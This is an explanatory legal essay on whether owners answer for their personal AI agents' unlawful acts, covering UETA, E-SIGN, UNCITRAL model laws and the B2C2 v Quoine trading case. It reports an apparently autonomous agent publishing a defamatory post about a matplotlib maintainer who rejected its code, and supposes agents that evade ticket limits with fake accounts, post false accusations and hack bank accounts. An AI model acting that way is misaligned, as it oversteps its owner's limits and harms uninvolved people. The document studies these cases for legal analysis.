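# Attributing the unlawful acts of personal AI agents to their owners

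## Personal agents, their owners and three legal questions

A personal AI agent is software that carries out open-ended tasks for one person and chooses the steps itself. It runs on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Once its owner connects it to a browser, email account, payment card or website, it can buy, book, write, post and log in without asking about each step. When an agent breaks the law or harms somebody, courts must decide who is legally responsible, largely using rules made for employees, products and simpler programs.

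By the end of 2026, handing small errands to software has become ordinary. In a July survey of 1,000 employed US adults by the company Storable, 64% said an AI had completed a real action for them in the previous six months. Booking an appointment or sending a message seems to count, so the figure does not show that most people hand over open-ended tasks.

Several large companies now offer shopping agents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* lists a checkout that OpenAI built into its chatbot, a similar feature for Perplexity's paying users, and Amazon's "Buy For Me", which sends a customer's payment and delivery details to outside merchants. Many of these products still ask for confirmation or cap the size of a purchase. OpenClaw, by contrast, is a program that people can run on their own machines and give its own accounts. Its owner largely decides whether the agent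 ever has to ask for confirmation.

Automated purchasing is much older than personal agents. A grocer's stock program might order forty cartons of milk whenever fewer than ten remain. Whoever wrote that rule knows what the program will order at any stock level, and if it orders wrongly, somebody can find the faulty line of code. A personal agent has no such line, because the owner supplies a goal and the agent works out the means. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) distinguishes three levels of agency in AI systems. At low agency a human sets both the goal and the means, at moderate agency the human sets only the goal, and at high agency the AI sets both. On this scale, the milk program has low agency and a personal agent has moderate agency.

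Better instructions narrow the gap but do not close it. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) point out that anticipating every scenario would be impossibly costly, so any instruction leaves things out. They add that a language model can behave differently when the same prompt is run twice, or when the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. An owner who has watched an agent do a job properly ten times therefore has decent evidence, but no guarantee, that it will do so the eleventh time. That will matter wherever a legal rule depends on what the owner could have foreseen.

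### The people involved

The owner is the person who sets up the agent and gives it tasks, whether or not they own the software. Other writers call this person the user, the operator or the principal, which is the legal term for someone who acts through another.

The developer is the company that makes the model or the agent product. These are often two companies, and Gabison and Xian separate "model providers" from "agent providers", who build their products mostly on other companies' models. The agent provider decides whether the product pauses before it pays, while the model provider has more influence over how the model responds to a pushy instruction. Rossini's *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026) finds gaps in the law of liability for agents, especially concerning model developers.

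Everyone else the agent affects is a third party. Some third parties, such as merchants and platforms, deal with the agent and can publish terms, demand a confirmation or block the account. Others, such as strangers the agent writes about or whose data it exposes, have agreed to nothing and usually learn that the agent exists through the harm it causes them.

It can be hard to work out what each of these people contributed, even when everyone cooperates. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted in Farrar's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (2026), argues that when an agent spreads one task over thousands of subagents, no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions afterward.

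### Whose act, what state of mind, whose loss

To ask whether an owner is "responsible" for an agent is to ask three things at once.

1. Whose act was it? Attribution is the legal step of treating an act as a particular person's act.
2. Did that person have the mental element that the rule requires? Depending on the rule, this may be intent, knowledge or carelessness.
3. Who bears the loss? Liability is the legal duty to pay, or exposure to punishment, and it may or may not follow from attribution.

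Attribution and liability go together so often that people confuse them, but either can occur without the other. If someone takes a stranger's umbrella from a stand, believing it to be their own, the act is attributed to them, but they are not a thief, because theft requires an intent to steal. When a delivery driver on duty runs into a cyclist, the employer usually has to pay, even though the employer was not driving. Lawyers call this vicarious liability, meaning liability for another's wrong because of one's relationship with them.

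With agents, too, the answers to the three questions can differ. A purchase can count as the owner's act although the owner never saw it. An act can count as the owner's without making the owner guilty of an offence, if the offence requires knowledge and the owner knew nothing. The loss can fall on the developer, the merchant, an insurer or the victim, regardless of whose act it was.

Some rules omit one of the three questions. Under strict liability, a person is liable for harm whether or not they were careless, so the second question does not arise.

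### Dana's tickets

One invented case will serve throughout. Dana tells her agent to get four concert tickets for Saturday for at most $600, and to "do what it takes". The agent then does three things:

- (a) It buys four non-refundable tickets for the wrong date, for $580.
- (b) It opens accounts in invented names to get round a limit of two tickets per customer.
- (c) It posts a false claim that a rival seller is a fraud.

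The first is a contract problem. Dana and the ticket seller disagree about whether she has bought the tickets and, if she has, whether she can return them. The agent stayed within her spending limit, but that didn't help her because the mistake was about the date.

The second is a statutory offence. Legislators have forbidden buyers to evade ticket limits, so a public authority may get involved as well as the platform, and what Dana knew or intended may matter much more than in (a). The third is a civil wrong, for which the injured person, here the rival seller, can sue for damages. The seller never dealt with Dana or her agent.

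Dana did not explicitly ask for any of these things. It is less clear whether "do what it takes" covered any of them, and the answer may differ among the three.

### The matplotlib case

Something close to (c) happened in February 2026. Scott Shambaugh is one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, and he reviews code that outsiders propose. An account named crabby-rathbun, apparently an OpenClaw agent, proposed a small speed improvement in reply to an item marked "Good first issue", and Shambaugh closed the proposal (Willison, 2026). The project requires a human in the loop for new code. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had also written up that item to give beginners something easy to learn on.

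The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had published about Shambaugh. The post was about 1,100 words long, named him and accused him of "gatekeeping", according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog.

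The owner came forward anonymously later that month and called the project a "social experiment". They had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about the work. They had given it separate accounts on an isolated virtual machine, and they switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. Their messages to it were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the owner usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The owner says they neither ordered the attack nor read it before it was posted. After complaints came in, the owner told the agent to "act more professional", and it kept running for six days after the post appeared. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports a conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed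 you, I apologize."

The owner also published the file that set the agent's personality. It contains no trick for bypassing a model's safeguards. It has lines such as "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", followed by prohibitions on being an asshole and on leaking private material, and then "Everything else is fair game." That last line functions roughly like Dana's "do what it takes".

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the owner ordered or approved the post, and a 5% chance that there was no agent and a human wrote the post or prompted it by hand. As evidence that the agent acted without direction, he cites a continuous 59-hour stretch of activity, long posts that came too fast for a person to have researched them, and a prose style unlike the owner's. But the owner is unidentified and has an obvious motive to play down their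 part, and nobody outside has seen logs beyond the agent's public activity. 404 Media is warier about such agents in general, and points to Moltbook, a social network supposedly for AI agents, where much of the activity was clearly human.

Liability depends heavily on whether the owner ordered the post or the agent acted alone. Shambaugh holds that the exact scenario hardly matters, because harassment of this kind is now easy and hard to trace either way, and that seems right about the harm. If the owner ordered the post, a person used a tool to attack someone, and the law has no special difficulty with that. If the agent acted alone, all three questions are open. Even then, Shambaugh distinguishes an owner who wrote a combative personality file, which made an attack predictable, from one whose file drifted as the agent edited it. Carelessness is easier to argue in the first case. Before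 arguing any of this, a claimant has to find the owner, and for days nobody came forward as this agent's owner.

The larger AI break-ins of 2026, such as the July attack on the platform Hugging Face that Farrar mentions, involved laboratories' test agents, not agents that private individuals had set up. Shambaugh describes his own case as the first of its kind.

### Whom users expect to pay

Most users do not expect to answer for an agent's mistakes, or at least do not think they should. Riskified, an online fraud prevention company, surveyed consumers in the United States and the United Kingdom, and HomePage News' *Consumer trust lagging adoption for agentic AI* reports that 50.8% of them held AI platforms responsible for unauthorised purchases. Forkast reports that 23.2% chose the retailer or brand, and 18.7% were willing to take responsibility themselves. The question covered both unauthorised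 and erroneous purchases, so these figures cannot show how many people would want the platform to pay for a purchase nobody asked for but would accept the cost of their own vague instruction. Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* reports the same expectation about platforms, along with little confidence that anyone would protect the customer.

In a Censuswide survey of 2,000 British adults about personal agents, 14% worried that using AI could get them into legal trouble, as did 21% of those aged 18 to 24, according to InternetUA's *84% британців не готові передавати ШІ-агентам значний контроль* (2026). TechRadar's *You could be responsible for what your AI does* adds that respondents were unwilling to accept responsibility themselves and that many blamed the agent's designer. But Jonathan Armstrong, a partner at the law firm Punter Southall, expects that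 in most cases the person using the AI will answer for the results, including unexpected ones.

Opinion polls measure views on blame in the abstract, but Carro and Lagnado tested them on a story much like Dana's. In their first study, 50 people read about a user who told an AI to generate money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the AI's blame at 78.4 and the user's at 45. A second study, with a little over fifty people in each group, varied who had chosen what.

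| Who chose what | Blame: user | Blame: AI | Causal role: user | Causal role: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 | 82 | 62.2 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 | 50.9 | 79.5 |
| AI chose the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 | 48 | 78.1 |

Almost all of the change is between the first row and the second. If the user had not named the illegal means, whether the user had set the goal made little difference to the readers. When a further experiment added the developer to the story, people saw the user as less of a cause, but the AI as no less of one.

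The readers were small groups of online volunteers judging a lurid piece of fiction, and nobody asked them who should pay. Carro and Lagnado think such intuitions still bear on the law, because decisions about legal causation often rest on common sense. If they do, they fit the law awkwardly, because the readers put most of the blame on the software, which has no money and cannot go to prison. A court that shared their view would have to move that blame onto the owner or the developer, or leave the loss with the people whose accounts the AI had emptied.

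## How electronic-transaction law makes an automated act the user's act

When an agent buys something from an online shop, the two computers may complete the order without a human at either end reading it first. This used to trouble contract lawyers, because a contract needs two parties who agree, and a program cannot agree in the legal sense. It is not a legal person and cannot intend to be bound. In the 1990s, drafters in the United States and at the United Nations began writing rules to stop courts from rejecting computer-made contracts on that ground.

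These laws contain two kinds of rule. Under a validity rule, a contract does not fail merely because no human reviewed it. An attribution rule identifies the person whose act it was. A seller who wants to be paid needs both, because a valid contract is of little use without someone to enforce it against. The validity rules are clear, but the attribution rules settle less than they appear to, and they matter more for a personal agent than they did for a stock program.

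### The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act

The main American text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, which the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted and recommended to the state legislatures. Twenty-three states had adopted UETA by December 2000, according to Gabriel (2000), who sat on the drafting committee. Every state except New York has now adopted it, as has the District of Columbia, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The drafters kept the Act narrow. They wanted an electronic order to be as valid as a paper one, and they left the rest of contract law, including the law of mistake, unchanged.

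Section 2(6) defines an electronic agent as software or another automated tool used "independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records", with no individual reviewing what it does or stepping in. A program that shops for Dana while she sleeps clearly meets this definition. A program that fills a basket and waits for her to press the button is a simpler case, because the drafters treat a click on "I agree" as the customer's own signature.

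The term "electronic agent" is misleading, because the UETA drafters describe such an agent in their official comments as a tool of the person who employs it. They add that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results, because the tool has "no independent volition of its own". This tool theory of attribution is harsher on users than ordinary agency law, in which an agent is a person with authority to act for someone else and the principal can sometimes refuse a deal that went beyond that authority. A tool has no authority to exceed, so on this theory the user cannot escape responsibility by arguing that the program went further than they had allowed.

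Attribution itself is in section 9(a). An electronic record, such as an order, is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". Taken alone, that is close to circular, and it does not mention machines. In the comment, however, the drafters explain that a person's acts include those of their human agents and those of their electronic agents. They give three examples of orders that belong to the buyer:

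- the buyer types their own name on an emailed purchase order;
- an authorised employee types the name for them;
- the buyer's computer, programmed to reorder stock as the grocer's milk program does, issues an order with the buyer's name on it.

The drafters write that the rule's purpose is to make sure that nobody ascribes an order to a machine instead of to "the person operating or programing the machine". In 1999 the operator and the programmer were often the same business. With a personal agent they are usually different, since Dana operates the agent and a developer she has never met programmed it. The drafters' introduction points to Dana, because they write there that the actions of such machines will bind "the user of the machine", whether or not a human reviewed the transaction.

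The drafters' comments make their wishes fairly plain, but legislatures enact the sections, and courts normally treat the comments only as guidance. Nothing in the wording of section 9(a) makes a program's act its user's act. The drafters also insist that the section changes no existing rule of attribution, and they assume that ordinary law would give the same answer in all three of their examples. Nobody doubts that for a program that reorders stock, but ordinary law might have no answer for software that chooses its own means.

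Section 9(a) lets the seller prove the link between the buyer and the order "in any manner". The drafters mention PINs, encryption keys and the line across the top of a fax that shows which machine sent it. They think a security procedure may be necessary when the supposed buyer claims that a hacker intervened. For Dana's agent, the login to her account and her stored card would normally be enough. They would show that the order came from her agent, but not whether somebody else had given it instructions.

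Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent and a human can also form one. The drafters wrote this rule to defeat the argument that there is no contract because no human intended one at that moment. They explain that when machines are involved, "the requisite intention flows from the programing and use of ..."

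For the grocer, both sources of intention are easy to find because the rule is in the code and the grocer switched the program on. TinyFish's *The Load-Bearing Word* says that with inventory systems in general, nobody has to infer what the user intended, because the source code records it. The developer who programmed Dana's agent had no intentions about Saturday's concert, so Dana's intention has to come entirely from her use of the agent. She connected a card, named an event and set a limit of $600. Those steps are plenty to establish her intention when the agent buys what she asked for, but they give much less basis for finding that intention when it buys something else.

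The drafters assumed a program that works only within "the technical strictures of its preset programming", but they knew this assumption might become outdated. They wrote that if machines gained the ability "to act autonomously, and not just automatically", learning from experience and devising new instructions for themselves, courts might construe the definition of electronic agent "accordingly".

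The drafters did not say which way courts should interpret the definition of "electronic agent" for learning machines. A court could widen the definition to include them, or it could decide that a machine with something like volition is no longer a tool. Widening it seems to fit the rest of the Act better, because in the comment to section 6 the drafters expect courts to apply the Act to "new and unforeseen technologies". But a wider definition only guarantees that the machine can take part in a valid contract. The drafters held the user responsible because the machine had no volition, and they pictured a machine that kept to its programming. They gave courts no other reason to hold the user responsible when a machine does not keep to it.

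### What the federal E-SIGN Act leaves out

Congress passed the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act, or E-SIGN, in June 2000. Qualifying state laws, such as UETA, can "modify, limit or supersede" its main provisions, so the federal rule probably matters most in New York, which has not adopted UETA. Wittie, a lawyer who observed the drafting of UETA, listed the states' power to displace these provisions among the new uncertainties the Act created.

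Under section 101(h) of E-SIGN, a court may not deny a contract legal effect solely because electronic agents helped to form it, so long as what the agents did is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

Suppose a New York ticket seller sues Dana for the price, and she answers that no human agreed to anything. Section 101(h) of E-SIGN defeats that answer only if her agent's action is legally attributable to her. E-SIGN has no test for attribution, so the seller must first establish it under other law. According to TinyFish, the Senate report on the predecessor bill left attribution to existing common-law principles. In a UETA state, the seller can use section 9(a), under which the test is whether the action was "the act of the person", and the comment about tools that explains the phrase.

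The condition is still useful because, without it, a careless reader could take section 101(h) to mean that Dana must honour any contract a program makes in her name, even if a thief is running the program. But the condition only refers to a rule and does not create it.

This gap caused very little trouble for twenty-five years, and TinyFish offers a convincing explanation. When a program does exactly what someone specified, the person who decided on the purchase is also the person whose act it was. With a personal agent, the two can differ. Dana decides to go to a concert, and the agent decides which seller to use, which seats to take and whether to accept a no-refund clause.

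### The United Nations texts

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) writes model laws, which national legislatures can adopt and adapt, and conventions, which bind the countries that join them. Gabriel explains that UETA's American drafters based it partly on UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce.

Article 13 of that model law attributes an electronic message to its "originator" if an authorised person sent it, or if it came from a system "programmed by, or on behalf of the originator to operate automatically". Much of the concern was impersonation. Someone who receives an order in a company's name wants to know whether the company sent it, and article 13 sometimes lets the recipient rely on the order even if an unauthorised person sent it.

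Kerr (1999), in *Spirits in a Material World*, took up other writers' description of this technique as a legal fiction, in which the law pretends that anything coming out of the computer comes from the human who controls it. Kerr preferred the fiction to the most dramatic alternative, which is to make the software a legal person. Personhood would protect a user whose program made an offer that no human could have foreseen, because the offer would be the program's. But a person with duties and no rights would be odd. It would also be hard to say which copy or component of a changing program was the person, and the public register that personhood seems to need would cost more than a few amendments to contract law.

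Kerr objected that the fiction had no limits. A human employee's power to bind an employer is limited, but Kerr pointed out that neither article 13 nor section 9 made any allowance for a program that acted in a manner "unknown, unforeseen or unauthorized" by the person who set it going. Kerr thought this was unjust and also bad for business, since merchants would hesitate to use autonomous software with an unlimited power to bind them. Kerr proposed borrowing suitable principles from agency law and using them alongside the attribution rule.

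Other drafters of the time tried different solutions. Kerr admired the draft Canadian act, which let electronic agents form contracts without needing a separate attribution rule. Under an American companion statute for software and data, also from 1999, no contract arose if the program's operations "resulted from fraud, electronic mistake or the like". That exception would have met Kerr's objection if anyone had defined "electronic mistake".

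Article 12 of the 2005 Electronic Communications Convention is a rule about validity. Under it, a contract between a human and an automated system, or between two automated systems, is not invalid solely because no human reviewed it. For attribution, UNCITRAL kept its older assumption that one of the parties, or someone acting for that party, had programmed or was operating the system.

That assumption fits a car maker's ordering computer well, but it is a poor description of Dana's agent. The developer did not program the agent on her behalf in any natural sense, and it may run on servers she doesn't control. UNCITRAL's (2025) guide to its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting starts from this newer arrangement, in which people contract through systems that third parties operate and others may have designed.

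The 2024 text applies to computer systems that can act without needing a natural person to review or intervene. Article 1(2) expressly includes non-deterministic systems, which can give different outputs for the same input, so the text covers language models. The drafters avoided calling such systems "autonomous", and avoided "decision" in article 5, so as not to imply that software has a will of its own. Much like the UETA drafters, they describe automated systems as tools, but they don't assume that a tool must be predictable.

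Article 5 is the validity rule. It covers the contract as a whole and also the separate steps in making and performing one, such as an insurer's automated rejection of a claim. Article 7 deals with attribution, in this order:

1. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing what an automated system does, that procedure governs between them. They may have agreed on it in a contract with each other or by accepting the rules of a platform.
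2. Otherwise, the action belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose".
3. A court may not deny attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected.
4. Other rules of law continue to govern the legal consequences.

The phrase "uses the system for that purpose" is doing what "programmed by, or on behalf of" did in 1996, and it suits a personal agent much better. In paragraph 66 of the guide, UNCITRAL explains that the aim is to find the person with the strongest link to the action, on an objective view of all the circumstances. The user does not have to know about the individual steps, and nobody has to establish the user's actual state of mind. Paragraph 66 gives five factors that may be relevant, which apply to Dana's tickets roughly like this:

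| Factor in paragraph 66 | Dana's tickets |
|---|---|
| Who deployed the system | Dana |
| Who controlled its operating parameters and the action | Dana set the task, the date and the budget; the developer determined how the agent goes about things |
| Who gained from the action | Dana gets the seats, and the developer perhaps a fee |
| The nature and purpose of the contract | A night out for Dana and three others |
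| Trade usages and the parties' past practice | A seller would probably look to the account and card behind the order |

Control is the only factor that gives the developer a significant role. UNCITRAL adds that the attribution rule does not depend on who counts as the system's operator, which also helps keep a company that merely hosts the agent out of the contract. An agent that steered its owner towards shops that were paying the developer would be a harder case, because the developer would both control the choice and gain from it.

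Article 7 also does not displace the law of agency. If Dana uses her AI agent to book a hotel for her employer, the booking is her act under article 7, and agency law determines whether the employer is bound.

Article 7(3) directly contradicts Kerr, because it attributes an act to the user even when the act is unexpected. A user who wants relief must rely on the law of mistake or on article 8, which covers unexpected actions but which legislatures can leave out.

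During the drafting, UNCITRAL also considered a rule for inferring what a user intended or knew from the system's design and the circumstances in which the user put it to work, which is very close to the UETA comment about programming and use. Delegates dropped the idea, mainly because legal systems' requirements vary so much, and left the matter to judges. Article 7 therefore covers only whose act it was, which seems cleaner than the UETA approach. The UETA comments use the tool idea to decide whose act it was and a theory of intention to decide whether there is a contract, and readers can easily mistake either for a complete answer.

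The 2024 model law has no force until a legislature enacts it. When UNCITRAL adopted it, more than 90 countries had enacted the 1996 Model Law, the 2005 Convention was in force in 18, and more than 30 had enacted the Convention's substantive provisions. The guide gives no such count for the 2024 text, which was new, so it is safest to treat article 7 as a recommendation unless a particular country's statutes show otherwise. The General Assembly recommended the text to all states in December 2024. Further changes may follow, because UNCITRAL's secretariat is consolidating the Commission's electronic-commerce texts into one, as UNCITRAL (2026) reports, and a working group may review the result.

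### A purchase that goes right

Suppose the seller has no limit per customer and the agent, as instructed, buys the four Saturday tickets for $580 while Dana is at work.

UETA covers the purchase even though Dana is not a business. One illustration from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws is a private car sale through an auction site. Both sides must have agreed to deal electronically, but a court can infer that from the circumstances. Here, the seller runs an online checkout and Dana has sent software to use it. Her agent and the checkout are both electronic agents under section 2(6).

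The order came from her account with her name and card on it, so by the reasoning in the comment to section 9(a) it is her act, just as if she had typed it. Under section 14(1), it doesn't matter that she found out about the purchase only that evening. Section 14(3) leaves the terms to ordinary contract law, so whether the seller's no-refund clause is part of the contract depends on the usual rules about website terms. Those rules ask whether the buyer had a chance to read the terms, and it is unclear what that means when the buyer is using a program.

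In New York the court would ask instead whether the agent's action was legally attributable to Dana under some other law. If the purchase matched her instructions, the court would almost certainly find that it was.

Under the 2024 Model Law, a court would begin with the seller's terms of use. If Dana had accepted a clause that treats every order from her account as hers, the clause might well be an agreed procedure under article 7(1), and the court could stop there. Sellers and platforms write these terms, which gives them a good deal of influence, but article 2(2) preserves consumer protection law, which might limit an unfair clause. If there were no such clause, the court would ask who used the system for the purpose of buying the tickets, and the five factors point to Dana. Article 5(1) then rules out any argument that the contract is invalid because nobody reviewed the order, so Dana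 has bought the tickets under this regime too.

### After attribution

If the agent instead buys tickets for the wrong date, as in (a), the order is still attributed to Dana. It came from her account and through her agent, she used the agent to buy tickets, and under article 7(3) her surprise alone does not make the act someone else's.

Attribution does not by itself require her to keep the tickets. Under section 9(b) of UETA, the effect of a record attributed to someone depends on "the context and surrounding circumstances", on what the parties agreed and on other law. Article 7(4) of the Model Law likewise leaves the legal consequences to other rules, and UNCITRAL describes attribution as ordinarily "a preliminary step" towards applying the rules on liability.

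An act can be attributed to a person and still have no legal effect. The UETA drafters give the example of a person who visits a website without identifying herself or indicating agreement to any terms. No legal relationship arises, even if someone later proves who she was.

Attribution also does not settle who finally pays. UNCITRAL expressly leaves open any claim that the user of a system may have against the company that designed or operates it. Dana could therefore owe the ticket seller $580 and still have a case against the developer. She could not use the agent as an excuse, because under article 10 a party that breaks a rule or a contract does not avoid the consequences merely because it used an automated system.

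Once a court has decided that the wrong-date order was Dana's act, it still has to decide whether her mistake lets her out of the contract. Section 10 of UETA lets people undo certain errors made when dealing with a seller's machine, and otherwise the ordinary law of mistake applies. A mistake by only one side (a unilateral mistake) usually excuses that side only if the other knew or should have known of it. When both sides have left the transaction to software, a court first has to work out whose knowledge counts.

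## Court cases on automated trades and orders that went wrong

In April 2017, two programs traded cryptocurrency with each other at about 250 times the market price. Singapore's courts had to decide whose knowledge counts under the law of mistake when algorithms make the contract. Simon Thorley tried the case in the Singapore International Commercial Court (*B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd*, 2019), and the Singapore Court of Appeal split four to one on the appeal (*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, 2020). Neither court knew of an earlier decision on how that law applies to such contracts.

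### An empty order book

Quoine ran an exchange where customers swapped one cryptocurrency for another. It was also the exchange's main market maker, keeping offers to buy and sell open so that customers always had someone to trade with. Quoine's chief technology officer, Mario Lozada, put its share of the market making at around 98%. A program placed Quoine's orders based on prices it copied from other exchanges. B2C2, an English company, also made markets on Quoine's exchange, using software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written almost alone.

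On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed the passwords on several systems but forgot to update the pricing program. The program could no longer read outside prices, so it stopped placing orders. An alert should have reported the fault, but it was switched off, and nobody at Quoine noticed for six days. Customers gradually used up the old orders, and by the night of 19 April the list of open orders for trading ether (ETH) against bitcoin (BTC) was almost empty.

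This hurt the firm Pulsar and the trader Yu Tomita, who had both borrowed ETH from Quoine. Quoine's system constantly checked whether borrowers could repay by simulating the cost of closing their positions using the orders then on the exchange. With hardly any orders left, the simulated cost rose steeply and the system classified both as close to default. It then bought ETH on their behalf, as Quoine had designed it to, at the best price on the exchange, however bad that was.

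The printout of Pulsar's purchases shows the price rising from 0.03949 BTC per ETH, close to the going rate of about 0.04. The last of Quoine's old orders was filled at 0.04233, and after that other traders were asking between 0.05 and 1 BTC. B2C2's orders arrived at 11.52 pm, priced at 9.99999 and 10 BTC. Nobody was offering ETH for less, so the system bought from B2C2.

B2C2 sold 309.2518 ETH that night and received 3,092.517116 BTC. At the going rate the ETH was worth a little over 12 BTC. B2C2's own software was then valuing a bitcoin at about $1,200 and an ether at about $50, so on its figures B2C2 had been paid some $3.7 million for about $15,500 of ETH. Pulsar had only about 13.5 BTC in its account, yet the system took more than 3,000 from it, leaving a negative balance. Lozada admitted in court that the system should have checked for funds. (Thorley counted seven trades at these prices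 and the appeal majority counted 13, but the totals are the same.)

The figure of 10 BTC came from a fallback that Boonen had written into B2C2's software. The software normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on an exchange. Without any orders it would have stopped, and Boonen wanted it to run day and night. He therefore had it always add an invented price, which he called a "deep price", to its own copy of the order list. For sales, this price was at first close to infinity, later about 50 BTC per ETH, and 10 BTC from June 2016.

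Boonen chose 10 partly because he regarded ETH, then a very new currency, as the riskier side of the trade. The figure was also low enough that an exchange would probably not reject the order, and it could serve as a safeguard if another part of B2C2's software failed. He wanted a price that B2C2 "would not regret" if somebody accepted it. The software limited the size of each sale, but it calculated size from the quantity of ETH and B2C2's internal valuation, ignoring the price in the order. No limit applied to how much BTC B2C2 could receive.

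At 6.15 the next morning Boonen emailed Quoine under the heading "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Strongly encouraged by Pulsar, Lozada decided to cancel the trades, and Quoine moved the coins back that day. By then B2C2's software had sold almost a third of the BTC on nine other exchanges, which it did automatically to limit B2C2's exposure. B2C2 sued Quoine for breach of contract and breach of trust.

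### Quoine's terms

Under Quoine's terms of use, once the exchange had filled an order, "such an action is irreversible". Quoine pointed to a risk statement it had posted on its website four weeks before the trades, which said that it might cancel a transaction based on an "aberrant value". Both courts held that the statement had never become part of the contract, because Quoine had uploaded it without telling customers that it changed anything. The Singapore Court of Appeal majority added that the statement would not have helped Quoine anyway, because in the majority's reading it covered prices that a failing system had miscalculated, and B2C2's software had quoted exactly the price Boonen gave it.

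Quoine also argued that the contract contained an unwritten term allowing it to reverse abnormal trades. This argument failed because a court will not imply a term that contradicts a written one, and the contract described trades as "irreversible."

Thorley listed seven things Quoine could have done to avoid liability, most of them easy. It could have updated the login, left the alert on, paused trading when the order list was empty, or checked that a borrower had the coins before spending them. Most simply, it could have written a clause allowing it to reverse abnormal trades, as other exchanges had. Quoine adopted one in September 2017, five months after the trades.

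That left the law of mistake, which in Singapore lets a mistake by one side undo a contract by two routes. At common law, the contract is void, as though it had never existed, if the other side actually knew that the first was mistaken about a term. In equity, a body of rules that judges developed to relieve hardship under the common law, the contract is voidable if the other side at least ought to have known of the mistake and also behaved unconscionably. A voidable contract stands until a court sets it aside.

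### What the programmer knew

Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, writing for the majority, doubted that there had been a relevant mistake. In the 1871 English case *Smith v Hughes*, a racehorse trainer bought new oats believing they were old. Such a buyer is bound even if the seller knows of his belief, unless the seller also knows that he thinks the contract promises old oats. Menon thought Pulsar and Tomita were in the trainer's position. They had assumed that Quoine's system would not break down, which was a belief about the circumstances of the trades. The price was a term, but both programs had dealt with it exactly as designed. Thorley had taken the opposite view and treated the belief that trades would happen near the market price as fundamental to the contracts.

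That was probably enough to defeat the common-law argument, but the majority also considered what B2C2 had known about the mistake, assuming that it did count. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades at 11.52 pm. On a strict view, that would protect every trader who uses software, because a person who does not know that a contract is being made cannot know that the other side has made a mistake.

Thorley thought that to find out why trading software quotes a particular price, one should ask the programmer, since whoever switches the program on may have no idea why it quotes 10 rather than 50. He contrasted this with a kitchen blender, where one can find out why it is running by asking the cook who put in the ingredients and pressed the button. The majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal agreed, relying on the fact that both programs were deterministic, so the same input always produced the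 same output. A court can therefore work back from the output to the human decision that explains it.

The majority held that knowledge acquired at any time from the writing of the program until the contract formed was relevant, whether it was the programmer's or that of the person running the program. So someone who writes a program innocently, later discovers that customers are making a mistake and leaves it running to profit from them cannot rely on their initial innocence. The majority asked whether the programmer knew, or ought to have known, that the offer "would only ever be accepted" by somebody making a mistake, and whether the programmer meant to profit from that.

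Quoine lost because it could not show that Boonen believed a sale at his fallback price could result only from a mistake. Boonen knew that the order list might empty, that his fallback price would then go out to the exchange, and that somebody's error, possibly his own, might be the cause. But he had other causes in mind too, in a volatile and unregulated market, and he thought a sale at that price unlikely in any case. He had never considered how Quoine's system treated borrowers. Thorley called this the most troubling part of the case, but accepted Boonen's evidence after a long cross-examination. He found the programming opportunistic, because it ensured that B2C2 would profit if something extraordinary happened, but not sinister.

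Thorley also did not think Boonen ought to have known. He imagined a reasonable person in Boonen's exact position, with Boonen's reasons for choosing the price, and found those reasons rational. A reasonable person who shares the programmer's reasoning will rarely know much that the programmer did not, so under this test what a programmer ought to have known differs very little from what they actually knew.

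Quoine argued that the 6.15 email proved Boonen had recognised a mistake as soon as he saw one. The majority replied that the email came after the contracts, so it could show only what he knew by then. They thought it helped B2C2, if anything, because someone who had set a trap for malfunctioning exchanges would hardly have rushed to report a malfunction.

Quoine had also asked the judges to imagine the traders meeting face to face on the floor of an exchange that night, where nobody would have agreed to such a price. The majority called this wholly artificial. The traders had chosen to deal through programs without knowing whether, or on what terms, a contract would result. Letting them review the deal before it closed would give them a right they had not bargained for.

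B2C2 therefore won its contract claim, but it lost its trust claim on appeal because the judges saw Quoine as closer to a bank that owed its customers their balances than to a trustee holding particular coins for them. Thorley didn't order Quoine to hand over the bitcoins. Their price had risen so much by the trial that he thought buying 3,000 of them would cause Quoine substantial hardship, so he left B2C2 to claim damages.

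### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, agreed with the majority about Quoine's terms of use. He also agreed that the common law offered no remedy, because there had been no mistake about a term. But he disagreed about equity, which he thought could apply to any sufficiently fundamental mistake. In his view, the judges should ask what a reasonable trader on that exchange would have thought had they known what was happening. If the only possible explanation was a gross error, he thought the losing side should be able to set the contract aside.

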